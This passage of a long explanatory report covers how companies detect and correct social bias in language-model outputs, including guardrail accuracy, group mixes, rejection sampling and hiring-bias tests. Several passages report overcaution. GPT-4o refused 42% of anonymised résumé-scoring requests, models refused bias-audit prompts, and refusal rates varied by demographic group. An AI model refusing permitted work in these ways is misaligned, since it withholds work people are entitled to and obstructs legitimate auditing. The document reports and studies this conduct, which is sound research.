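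The measure is questionable, because a model can restore a name correctly from the facts in the passage without relying on a stereotype. One of the paper's examples is also worrying, because the correction deletes a complaint about discrimination. The uncorrected model wrote about a Dalit candidate who faces discrimination during an election. In the corrected text, which the paper presents as the fair version, a teacher observes that "personal identity can influence public engagement in various ways".

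### How well detectors work

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of detectors on 46,781 English texts drawn from twelve existing data sets. The table compares Llama Guard 3, a widely used guardrail model, with DeBERTa-v2-XL, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. The F1 score combines precision with the true positive rate, and 100 is perfect.

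| Data set | Type of bias | Llama Guard 3 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 16.8 | 94.7 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0 | 100 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 35.9 | 77.2 |
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written toxic text | 84.1 | 82.8 |

Llama Guard recognises hate about as well as the specialised model, but it is nearly useless for recognising stereotypes, so it is the wrong tool for a company that wants to stop biased reference letters.

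DeBERTa's scores probably overstate its ability, though. It was trained on other texts from the same data sets, several of which reuse the same sentence templates. The researchers removed test texts that were nearly identical to training texts, but a perfect score on BEC-Pro still suggests that the model learned the format. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) shows how much accuracy can drop on unfamiliar data. A classifier trained on ToxiGen was right about 90% of the time on ToxiGen, but only 41% to 60% of the time on four other data sets.

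F1 is also a lenient measure on this benchmark. About 70% of the texts are biased, so a detector that flagged every text would score about 82. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 84 without being given any examples, and it wrongly flagged 69% of the unbiased texts. Even DeBERTa wrongly flagged 22.5% of them, while missing 4.7% of the biased ones. Some of the unbiased texts are hard to classify, such as a comment objecting that people take every black person for a criminal.

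Detectors also miss bias against some groups more often than bias against others. Majumdar and colleagues found that even the best fine-tuned models had a miss rate about 20 points higher for the type of group they detected worst than for the type they detected best. Bias about nationality and physical appearance was the hardest to detect. DeBERTa's miss rate differed by up to 28 points between texts attacking people over both gender and sexual orientation and texts attacking them over only one.

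BiasGuard itself is a model with 14 billion parameters that reasons through a set of written rules before it gives a verdict. One rule states that a text criticising a stereotype is not biased, which addresses the problem of the earlier example filter that flagged complaints for quoting slurs. Fan and colleagues reported how often each detector was right and how often it wrongly flagged a text. These are averages over the five collections:

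| Detector | Right | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.8% | 9.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 52.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 74.0% | 9.2% |
| BiasGuard | 75.7% | 8.8% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the rules. Adding them to GPT-4o's prompt halved its wrong flags and brought it close to BiasGuard, without any training. A company can do the same in an afternoon, and would have to decide what it means by bias to write the rules.

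Evaluations can overstate how much bias a guardrail removes in practice. Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, used 10,360 prompts that ask for advice about people, such as whether to hire a candidate who belongs to a stigmatised group. They ran each prompt through a guardrail and counted the model's answer as unbiased if the guardrail flagged the prompt.

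| Guardrail | Prompts flagged | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Share of biased answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 31.9% | 24.6% | 14.2% | 42% |
| Mistral Moderation API | 23.5% | 32.9% | 25.1% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.6% | 33.5% | 32.1% | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. The Mistral guardrail blocked 23.5% of the prompts and removed about 23.5% of the biased answers, no better than blocking the same share of prompts at random. Llama Guard did worse than chance. Only Granite Guardian did better than chance, and only with its general harm setting. With its social bias setting, it flagged 0.76% of the prompts and removed almost no biased answers.

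The guardrails often flagged prompts for the wrong reason. Llama Guard marked only 44 of the 10,360 prompts as hate, and it treated a mention of "having sex for money" as a sex crime. The study screened only the questions, though, and when a question asks whether to hire somebody with a criminal record, any bias is in the answer. These results are a good argument for checking outputs, but they don't show how well the same guardrails would do that.

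### When bias is rare

Benchmarks contain plenty of biased texts, but a working assistant may produce few. Suppose that it writes 10,000 texts, of which 2% are biased, and that a filter catches 80% of the biased texts and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones:

| | Biased | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

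The filter makes 160 correct blocks and 490 wrong ones, so three out of four blocked texts were fine. In general, if a share p of the texts is biased,

precision = p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the filter's true and false positive rates. For half the blocks to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to 1.6%. DeBERTa's error rates on the benchmark would give 191 correct blocks and 2,205 wrong ones, although ordinary letters should be easier to clear than the benchmark's trickier texts.

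Some filters have very few false positives, but they miss a lot of harmful text. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators on written prompts. OpenAI's Moderation API wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless prompts in standard American English but caught just 30% of the toxic ones. At those rates, a filter would correctly block 60 of the 10,000 texts, wrongly block 21, and let 140 biased texts through.

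In the example with 490 wrong blocks, blocking makes sense only if letting a biased text through is more than about three times as bad as losing a clean one. Rewriting turns those wrong blocks into unnecessary edits, which are usually a much smaller problem. Reranking has no threshold and so no false alarms, but the company pays for extra drafts of all 10,000 texts to improve 200. A filter like this is often best used to choose which texts a person reads, because reviewing 650 texts is feasible and reviewing all 10,000 is not.

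### Who bears the errors

The 490 wrongly blocked texts will rarely be spread evenly across groups. Kim and colleagues cite two studies for the false flags on African American English mentioned earlier. One is a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. The other, a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, linked such errors to superficial features of the dialect.

Their own experiment shows that the problem persists. They used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties, then translated everything back to check that the meaning was preserved. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. A prompt for a photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. Random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount did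 not reproduce the pattern, so the filters were reacting to the dialect, not just to unfamiliar spelling.

The errors go in both directions. The same filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's API caught a smaller share of toxic prompts in dialect, by 3.1 percentage points for African American English and 4.6 for Jamaican English. A company therefore can't assume that its filter is too strict with a dialect, and has to measure both error rates before trying to equalize them.

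Reranking can have the same fault, but it is harder to notice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score text by how much people would like it, often score standard English higher than African American English. If a company reranks drafts with such a model, the drafts in dialect will rank lower, and this will not appear in any log of blocked texts.

Other errors depend on whom a text is about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 requests for demeaning content from an existing data set, wrote a version of each for 41 groups, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. All the requests were harmful, so a fair guardrail would refuse them equally often for every group.

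All three models refused requests about some groups more often than others. Requests about Mexicans, Jews and transgender people were among the most often refused, and requests about Americans, Canadians, French people, Taoists and heterosexuals among the least. The one exception was that GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. When a prompt combined an often refused group with a rarely refused one, such as a transgender identity with a rarely refused nationality, the models tended to refuse about as often as they did for the often refused group alone. Turning on Gemini's optional output filter made little difference, so most of these refusals seem to come from the model's training.

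A guardrail might reasonably be stricter about demeaning text aimed at people who already face violence, because such text may do more harm. That could justify part of this pattern, but it doesn't explain why Taoists got the least protection of any religion in the study. The guardrail seems to have learned to associate certain names with danger more than to recognize demeaning requests.

The same tendency can deprive people of help with harmless requests. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) gave Llama 2 models non-toxic prompts and found that safety measures reduced helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested whether refusals depended on who was asking by putting a short user biography before a sensitive request. In the hiring assistant, a guardrail might similarly block a letter because it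 mentions an employee's work for a transgender support group.

### Differences that no single text shows

A filter judges one text at a time. Some bias exists only as a difference between texts, and a better filter wouldn't find it.

Suppose readers rate reference letters from 1 to 10 for how strongly they support the candidate. The assistant's letters for men average 7.5 and its letters for women with the same careers average 7.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A filter that blocks letters below 4 will block almost none of them and leave the gap at about 0.5, because a letter that scores 7 has nothing wrong with it when judged on its own.

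Raising the minimum rating helps a little. If the assistant redraws any letter rated below 7, it will redraw half of the women's letters and 31% of the men's. Assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, the letters it keeps average 7.8 for women and 8.0 for men. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.2, but every letter is now full of high praise, and employers will learn to discount it.

The assistant cannot reliably check a letter for bias by writing a counterfactual pair, one version for Kelly and one for Joseph, and comparing their strength, because letters vary too much from draft to draft. Kelly's letter would be the stronger one in about 36% of pairs, despite the bias against her. Even with eight drafts for each name, the standard error of the difference is 0.5, as large as the gap. One hundred pairs reduce it to 0.14, which is enough to detect the bias in an audit but far too many to write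 for every letter.

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found differences of this kind in 20 models that accept images. They attached a photograph presented as the user's own and asked for a story about an imaginary person, which the photograph should not affect. The models wrote more stories about mechanics for male users and more about nurses for female users. They also wrote more about lawyers for White users and more about health workers for Black users.

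The researchers scored the difference in the characters' traits on a scale from 0, for no difference, to 100. For gender, GPT-5 scored 14.5, GPT-4o 26.3 and the worst open model 48.0. With 500 stories per gender, some difference would appear by chance, so the lower scores overstate the bias somewhat. The scores measure differences across many stories, but a single story about a nurse is not objectionable, and no filter should block it.

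Guardrails can even hide such bias from the people looking for it. In older tests, auditors show a model a photograph and ask, for instance, whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. In four of these tests, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%, leaving too few answers to measure bias. When Hirota and colleagues instead asked models to write stories and do other unrelated tasks, no model refused.

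### The case against patching outputs

Ranjan, Grover and Polyzou (2026), in *POSITION*, argue that correcting a model's output leaves the bias in the model. The model still associates nurses with women, and the filter only hides this in the texts where it detects it. They add that filters miss bias in how a story is told, for instance when the protagonists are always from the majority group and minorities mostly appear with passive verbs. Corrections can also damage meaning. A filter might change "maternal leave" to "parental leave" in a text about healthcare during pregnancy, or delete a legitimate discussion of racism because it mentions racial stereotypes.

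The second and third objections apply mainly to filters that use lists of words and phrases. A detector that reasons about a text's intention, as BiasGuard does, should make fewer of these mistakes, though it still makes many. The objection about symptoms is weaker than it sounds, because an applicant is harmed by the letter rather than by the associations behind it. Gallegos and colleagues also found in their survey that bias inside a model is only very weakly related to bias in its behaviour. The objection does hold for differences between texts, because these keep getting past the filter.

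Filters have practical advantages that other methods can't easily match. They are fast. The detectors that Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned took between 13 and about 100 milliseconds per text. A company can also replace a detector without changing the model that writes the letters. Filters work on closed models too, and Ranjan and colleagues concede that companies renting such models have to rely on corrections after the text is generated.

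A filter is also easy to audit because it records what it flagged and often why. Gueorguieva and Caliskan used this kind of record to discover that the guardrails were flagging prompts for the wrong reasons. A company gets that benefit only if someone reads both the record and a sample of the texts that passed.

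## Setting and enforcing the mix of groups across many texts

Filters are least useful for the hiring assistant's training material, where any bias lies in how often the fictional chief executives are women, Muslims or people over sixty. To correct it, the company has to decide what the mix of groups should be and then find a way to produce that mix.

### The missing target

Equalized odds and calibration don't apply to invented characters, which have no true labels. Fairness through unawareness doesn't help either, because a request for "a CEO in the United States" mentions no group, so the model satisfies that criterion whoever it invents. The company can only compare each group's share of the characters with a reference share that somebody has to supply.

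Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. In their test, women made up 77% to 100% of the American chief executives that the six models produced. Women make up 33.0% of real American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would be 50.0%. All six models exceed all three figures, so it is fairly easy to judge that they produce too many women. A model that produced 42% women would have too many compared with real chief executives, but too few by the other two standards.

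They argue that a target needs four commitments, and they make their own choices for ordinary stories set in the present:

1. The evaluator states what the model is sharing out, for what use, and what counts as one output. Here, each invented main character is one chance for a group to appear in a role.
2. The evaluator says whose representation counts, and defends the choice. Zheng's team chose the residents of the named country. They left out workforce shares, which reflect schooling, hiring and discrimination, but would accept them from someone who openly wants to simulate a real workforce.
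3. The evaluator decides how much weight each of those people gets. Equal weight per person gives every group its share of the population.
4. The evaluator picks the categories and the data, such as a census, that turn the rule into numbers.

Another rule is to give each category equal weight, but this produces odd results. The American census data in the study have eight racial and ethnic categories, so each would get 12.5% of the characters. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.19% of the population, so their share of the characters would be about 66 times their share of the population. If the census office split its Asian category in two, the share of Asian characters would rise from 12.5% to 22.2%, even though the population had stayed the same.

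An evaluator who uses a score against a target to judge fairness has to argue that distance from the right target measures unfairness, and that the target in use is close enough to the right one. Zheng and colleagues concede that they haven't established the second point, because they compared only two possible populations and two ways of weighting.

AP-Bench is a benchmark based on these choices. Six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 51,840 short texts about people in six jobs and 12 places. The benchmark uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far a model's mix is from the target, with 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no group in common. A model that wrote 90% of its chief executives as women would score 0.15 against an even split and 0.27 against the actual workforce.

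The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61 against the population targets, averaged over race, religion and sexual orientation. A model that matched the targets exactly would rarely score above 0.033 by chance. The average excludes gender because the population data record sex instead.

The researchers then replaced every population target with equal shares per category and scored the same texts again. The averages fell only a little, to between 0.46 and 0.56, but the score for a single combination of place, job, format and trait rose or fell by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. With tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the combinations changed classification. An evaluator can therefore change many of the findings by choosing different targets, even when the model stays the same.

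These scores come from prompts that required the models to state each character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. Without that instruction, only gender came up often enough to compare all six models. The scores therefore show which traits models assign when they have to, and ordinary stories may leave most of these traits out.

The company could defend several targets for the mix of groups in its training material. It could match the country's population, or it could match its own staff so that managers practise on situations they will meet. Matching national workforce shares has a drawback, because material with two male chief executives for every woman could teach new managers to expect that ratio.

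### Discarding drafts by group

Once the company has a target, the simplest way to reach it is to discard drafts according to the character's group, a form of rejection sampling. *Fairness in Generative Modeling* (Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a recipe developed for images of faces, but nothing in it is specific to images.

Suppose a model writes biographies of invented people, 75% of them men, and the company wants an even split. It divides each group's target share by its current share, which gives 0.50/0.75 = 2/3 for men and 0.50/0.25 = 2 for women. It then divides both results by the larger one to get the share of drafts to keep, which is one third of those about men and all of those about women. Out of 100 drafts, the company keeps 25 about men and 25 about women and discards the other 50.

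The largest ratio is also the average number of drafts the company pays for to keep one text, which is two in this example. If only 1% of a model's chief executives were men, an even split would take 50 drafts per text. If the model never wrote about men, discarding drafts couldn't help.

The company has to measure each group's current share on its own prompts, because the shares change with the wording and language of the prompts. In Zheng and colleagues' preliminary test of one model, 68% of the characters were women when the prompts were in English, and 43% were women when matching prompts were in Chinese.

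Selecting drafts for quality can shift the shares too. Zameshina's team found that a classifier labelled 71.6% of an image model's faces white and 4.6% Black. In a version that searched 40 candidates for better technical quality, the shares were 81.3% and zero. A company that reranks drafts should therefore measure the mix after reranking. It may do better to pick the best draft within each group than the best draft overall.

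Rejection sampling also needs a program that identifies each character's group from the text. Pronouns usually indicate gender, but religion and ethnicity are harder to identify. Suppose the program mislabels 10% of each group in the biography example. It will count 70% men and 30% women, so the company will keep three sevenths of the drafts labelled as men and all those labelled as women. The kept texts will be split evenly according to the labels, but only 39% of them will be about women.

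### Steering instead of discarding

Rejection sampling generates drafts that are then discarded. *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess et al., 2024) instead proposes steering the model while it serves users. A program counts down the outputs left before each group must appear, and resets a group's count whenever that group appears. When one group has one output left, or two groups each have two left, and so on, the program adds an instruction to the next request that names one of them. It ignores requests that already specify a group and requests unrelated to the role in question.

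With four groups and a deadline of 50, a model could draw 47 Asian business leaders in a row before the program forced one from each of the other groups. Every group would appear, but one could still have 94% of the outputs while the others had 2% each. The researchers prove that groups' shares can differ by at most 1 − (number of groups ÷ deadline), which is 0.92 here. A deadline of four would force strict rotation, but the program would have to intervene constantly. The method suits a company that wants to stop groups from vanishing. A company that wants particular shares can more simply draw a group at random for each request, using the target probabilities, and name it in the prompt.

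The evidence that enforcement works comes from tests on image generators and is mostly a before-and-after comparison. The Chinese model GLM-4 drew almost only white people when prompted for overweight people, and the enforced sequence was far more mixed. The guarantee depends on the model following the added instruction and the classifier labeling the result correctly.

Their measurements without enforcement show why the company needs a separate count for each role. In images of successful business leaders, men and women each appeared at least about once every five images. In images of poor people, the longest wait for a woman was between 13 and 20 images. Pooling the roles would hide such differences, because an assistant that made every chief executive a man and every nurse a woman could still have a perfect overall mix.

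### What discarding leaves unchanged

Discarding drafts by group changes how many texts there are about each group, but the texts about any one group stay the same on average. To see this, let πₐ be the share of drafts about group a, and let Qₐ(x) be the probability that a draft about that group is the text x. If the company keeps a share kₐ of the drafts about each group, then among the texts it keeps,

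P(group a and text x) = πₐ kₐ Qₐ(x) / Σ_b π_b k_b

Adding this up over all texts gives the group's new share, πₐ kₐ / Σ_b π_b k_b. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of the text within the group:

P(text x | group a) = Qₐ(x)

Because kₐ cancels, if 30% of the biographies of women dwell on their husbands before the correction, 30% will do so afterwards. The same goes for factual errors, dull prose and lack of variety.

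The result holds only if the decision to keep a draft depends solely on the character's group. Suppose the program that identifies gender relies on words such as "husband". It will mistake some biographies of women that lack those words for biographies of men, and the company will discard two thirds of these misclassified biographies. The remaining biographies of women will mention husbands more often than before.

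### Equal shares, unequal quality

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, ask how unequal the texts can still be when the groups' shares are right. They name two existing criteria that concern only shares. A model satisfies "equalized generative odds" if all groups have equal shares of its output, and "matching generative odds" if each group's share matches its share in a target collection, such as real biographies. Despite their names, these criteria are not closely related to equalized odds, because neither uses a true label.

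Their own criterion compares quality within groups. They measure quality by an f-divergence, a family of distances between the target distribution P and the model's distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. (An extra term covers texts that exist in the target but that the model never writes.) Different choices of f give familiar measures, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A model satisfies equalized generative treatment, within a tolerance δ, if for every two groups a and b

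|D(Pₐ‖Qₐ) − D(P_b‖Q_b)| ≤ δ

In words, the model has to imitate real biographies of women about as well as it imitates real biographies of men.

When the shares match the target, the overall divergence is the average of the group divergences, weighted by group size, so it doesn't determine the divergence of each group. Vérine and colleagues prove by construction that if the target has equal shares, then for almost any overall divergence ε and any gap γ smaller than ε, some model has matching shares, an overall divergence of exactly ε, and one group whose divergence is at least γ higher than every other group's. For example, with two groups, an overall divergence of 0.10 and a gap of 0.09, the group divergences are 0.145 and 0.055.

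They describe this as performance that can be "arbitrarily worse" for one group, which overstates the theorem. The gaps the theorem covers are smaller than the overall divergence, so they shrink as the model improves. The averaging formula also limits each group's divergence to the overall figure divided by the group's share. If the overall divergence is 0.10, the divergence for a group with half the texts can't exceed 0.20. For a group with 2% of the texts, the limit is 5, which is higher than some divergences can ever reach. Good overall quality with matching shares therefore gives large groups some protection but small groups almost none.

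To see how large the gaps are in practice, the researchers had four small language models write short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. About 75% of the biographies in their data are of men. The researchers measured precision and recall, which mean something different here than they do for a filter. Precision is the share of the model's texts about a group that resemble real biographies of that group. Recall is the share of real biographies that resemble something the model writes, so it measures variety.

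| Model | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 55.7% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 53.1% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, pretrained | 66.2% | 87.1% | 97.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 62.6% | 84.9% | 96.8% | 90.3% |

The gap reaches 25 points in precision and 15 in recall. The models' biographies of women are more often realistic but less varied, as one would expect of a model that has learned a few kinds of women's lives well. Which group the models serve better depends on whether realism or variety matters more.

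Vérine and colleagues write in the main text that they matched the shares for these models, but in the appendix they write that they ran rejection sampling only on image models, because it was too resource-intensive for text. This discrepancy makes little difference to these figures, because precision and recall describe texts within one group, and discarding texts by group does not change what the texts within a group are like.

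Overall scores can also hide differences between groups. In a demonstration with generated faces, researchers added heavy noise and duplicates to the men's images and left the women's unchanged. Overall precision was 77% and recall was 60%, close to the 79% and 60% for a set with mild damage to both groups. But in the set where only the men's images were damaged, recall was 1.5% for men and 91.2% for women.

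### Training for the worst-served group

Since discarding can't close these gaps, Vérine and colleagues use a training method called min-max fine-tuning, which aims to make the largest group divergence as small as possible. The training program keeps a running average of the model's loss on each group. At every step, it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on only the group with the highest average. Using a running average prevents one odd batch from changing which group is chosen.

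They also prove that treating groups equally can increase a model's overall divergence. If a model has matching shares and treats groups equally within δ, its overall divergence is at least the hardest group's divergence under the best attainable model, minus δ. Suppose the best attainable divergence is 0.05 for biographies of men and 0.20 for biographies of women, and 75% of the biographies are of men. The best overall divergence is then 0.0875, but a model that treats both groups equally has an overall divergence of at least 0.20. Than's theorem about average losses, described earlier, has the same form.

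Min-max worked well on images. With one face generator, it cut the gap in precision from 2.0 points to 0.1 and the gap in recall from 4.2 to 0.2. The recall gap narrowed because men's recall fell from 91.7% to 86.6%, while women's fell less, from 87.5% to 86.4%. Neither group gained variety, much as Group 2 gained nothing when coin flips equalized the bias filter's error rates. The researchers call the result a redistribution of errors.

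The gains on text were modest. For the larger Llama model, the gap in precision fell from 25.4 points to 22.3, and the gap in recall fell from 15.1 to 12.9. Precision rose by 1.7 points for men and fell by 1.4 for women, who had started higher. Simply giving the under-represented group more weight during training did about as well, with gaps of 22.9 points in precision and 12.3 in recall.

Even that result may overstate the method's benefit. For images, the paper calculates the combined gap as the difference between the two groups' totals of precision and recall, so opposite gaps partly cancel, while for text it adds the two gaps together. If the text gap is calculated the same way as the image gap, min-max reduces it by between 0.4 and 1.3 points for three of the text models and increases it by 2.1 for the smallest. The researchers fine-tuned only small add-on components, for a few hours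 on a single chip, and suggest that the limited training held back the results. Longer training might improve them, but these experiments don't show that it would.

### Stereotypes inside the stories

Precision and recall measure how closely texts resemble real ones, so a model could score well on both and still reproduce stereotypes. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) looked for stereotypes directly. The team, mostly from the AI-testing company Giskard, collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as being Jewish or having a low income, and a situation, such as playing chess or going to jail, and left the rest to the model. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits, using a list of 19 that included education, job and health.

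The researchers recorded an association when it was statistically significant and the second trait was at least twice as common as it was in general:

P(second trait | fixed trait) / P(second trait) ≥ 2

This produced 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated them, with about eight people rating each one, and the researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 on a five-point scale. Every model produced around 200 benign associations, such as older people being retired, and between 20 and 45 harmful ones. Non-binary characters were disproportionately likely to work in the arts in all 23 models, and Jewish characters were disproportionately likely to work in finance in 12 of them.

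Larger and more capable models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, the benchmark of ambiguous questions, so such tests can no longer distinguish leading models. But every model in the study showed harmful associations.

Each prompt fixed the first trait, so these associations lie within groups, and discarding texts by group does not change them. Correcting the shares can even spread a stereotype. Suppose 2% of a model's characters are Jewish and 40% of those work in finance. If the company raises the Jewish share to 10%, 40% of the Jewish characters still work in finance, and the number of Jewish financiers per 1,000 stories rises from 8 to 40.

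In the other direction, ten models made characters disproportionately likely to be Jewish when the prompt said they were rich. The company could correct this skew by discarding some drafts about rich people based on the characters' religion. It could also filter by combinations of traits, for example by keeping fewer drafts with Jewish financiers. This would work for a handful of known stereotypes, but the 19 traits have 79 possible values, which form almost 2,900 pairs. Getting a model to show every pair even once is hard. When Cheng and colleagues asked GLM-4 for 80 varied pictures of successful people, the pictures covered less than 40% of the possible pairs from just four traits.

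The company would also have to repeat the work in each language. Le Jeune and colleagues found that roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Their British panel, which was 90% white, probably missed some harmful associations that people elsewhere would recognise, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. But the prompts asked for stories that reveal the character's background, and ordinary stories may reveal less.

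Asking a model to judge its own stories is risky too. The models' harm ratings agreed moderately with the panel's (rank correlation 0.62), but the models underrated harm in associations about education, employment and income, which were among the traits with the most harmful associations.

The researchers compared their neutral prompt with one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters and one that forbade stereotypical depictions. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, while asking for diversity made little difference. A company that sets the mix by naming a group in the prompt can add a ban on stereotypes to the same prompt at almost no cost, though it would still have to check the stories.

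## Testing for group signals that remain after correction

A company can equalize two groups' average results while its model still treats people differently based on hints about their group. Suppose the company deletes names and pronouns from every résumé, but its hiring model scores applicants differently based on hobbies that suggest their gender. This is proxy leakage, in which a protected attribute still affects results through proxies after someone has removed or corrected its explicit mention. Group averages may not reveal it, so the company has to vary the hints and check whether the results change.

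### A test for leakage

The test has five steps:

1. Build counterfactual pairs from real inputs, such as past applications.
2. Remove the explicit attribute from both versions, and apply any other correction the company uses.
3. Vary one proxy at a time, such as a language, a club or a dialect. Then vary several together, because weak hints can add up.
4. Compare the outcomes, including scores, acceptance rates and refusals.
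5. Train a probe, which is a classifier that tries to guess the group from the output alone.

The company should also run some identical inputs twice. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and rewording a prompt in ways unrelated to any group can also change the answer. A gap between groups means little unless it is larger than these differences.

The probe is most useful for letters and other texts. If it predicts the group better than chance on letters it has not seen before, a group signal remains after the correction. That doesn't prove harm, because letters can differ for good reasons. For example, if more of the women applied for nursing jobs, any mention of nursing helps predict gender. A failed probe is only weak evidence that no signal remains, since a better classifier might find one.

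For yes/no decisions, the probe adds nothing to the fourth step. If 50% of Group 1 and 38% of Group 2 get a yes, the best guess is that everyone with a yes belongs to Group 1 and everyone else to Group 2. Averaged over the two groups, this guess is right 56% of the time, or (1 + 0.12)/2, where 0.12 is the difference between the two yes rates.

### How many cases the test needs

To compare acceptance rates between two groups, a company needs roughly this many independent cases in each:

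n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the acceptance rate and d is the gap the company wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. With acceptance near 50%, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0004 = 9,800 cases per group. Detecting a gap of 12 points takes only about 270.

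A few hundred cases are enough to find a gap like the one between 50% and 38%, which would fail the 80 percent rule of thumb. But a test with 270 cases per group would detect a real two-point gap less than 10% of the time, so a company that finds "no significant difference" in such a test learns very little about small gaps.

The cases also have to be independent. Ten versions of each of 980 résumés make 9,800 cases, but if the results for versions of the same résumé have a correlation of 0.5, the 9,800 cases provide only about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

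Testing with counterfactual pairs takes fewer cases, because the applicant's qualifications cancel out within each pair. If a share s of the pairs gets two different verdicts, the test needs about 7.84 × s / d² pairs. With s at 10%, detecting a two-point gap takes about 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 requests to the model instead of 19,600. However, a pair measures only the effect of the hint that the evaluator changed. Real applicants from two groups differ in many ways at once, so the company should also compare the results of real applicants from each group.

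Testing many proxies further increases the number of cases needed. If a company runs ten independent tests of proxies that have no effect, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it has a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. Accepting only a 0.5% risk in each test keeps the overall risk below 5%, but detecting a two-point gap then takes about 16,600 cases per group.

### Deleting the name

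A company that rents its model can delete names, add an instruction to be fair, or rewrite the input, all of which change the input rather than the output.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested name removal in Japanese. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and made 24 versions of each, 12 with male first names and 12 with female first names. Five models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs. On average, the same résumé scored 0.16 points higher with a female name than with a male name.

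A privacy filter then replaced every name with a placeholder, and the female advantage shrank by 0.135 points from a baseline of 0.139 in that comparison. The name therefore carried the gender signal in this experiment. This doesn't show that deleting names is enough, because the male and female versions were identical without the name and any remaining difference could only be noise. Résumés of real men and women differ in other ways, and details such as activities and hobbies together revealed gender in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. A college affiliation can similarly let race affect a decision, as an experiment described under model editing shows.

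Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, identical prompts got the same score only 83% of the time. The differences between repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the gender gap, so a single pair of scores can't be used as evidence of bias.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which the placeholder had replaced the name, so they had to leave it out of the name-removal results. They attribute the refusals to a clash with the model's safety filter, and advise companies to check for such clashes before anonymizing applications. A company that treated every refusal as a rejection would turn away about two in five applicants for no reason. A more ordinary placeholder, such as "Candidate 17", might avoid the problem, but the researchers tested only one placeholder.

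### Telling the model to be fair

The Japanese study also tested an instruction to completely ignore the candidate's name and gender and judge only the work history. The average female advantage fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The margin of error in that analysis runs from a 0.07-point reduction to a 0.02-point increase, so the instruction may have removed as much as two fifths of the bias, or none of it. The gap shrank for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini but grew for Llama.

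Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two other prompts on seven models that are now several generations old. They used 120 résumés, with either gendered names or neutral names followed by pronouns. In separate requests, they asked the models how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women less money. A company that tested only the hiring decision would have missed the bias against women in pay.

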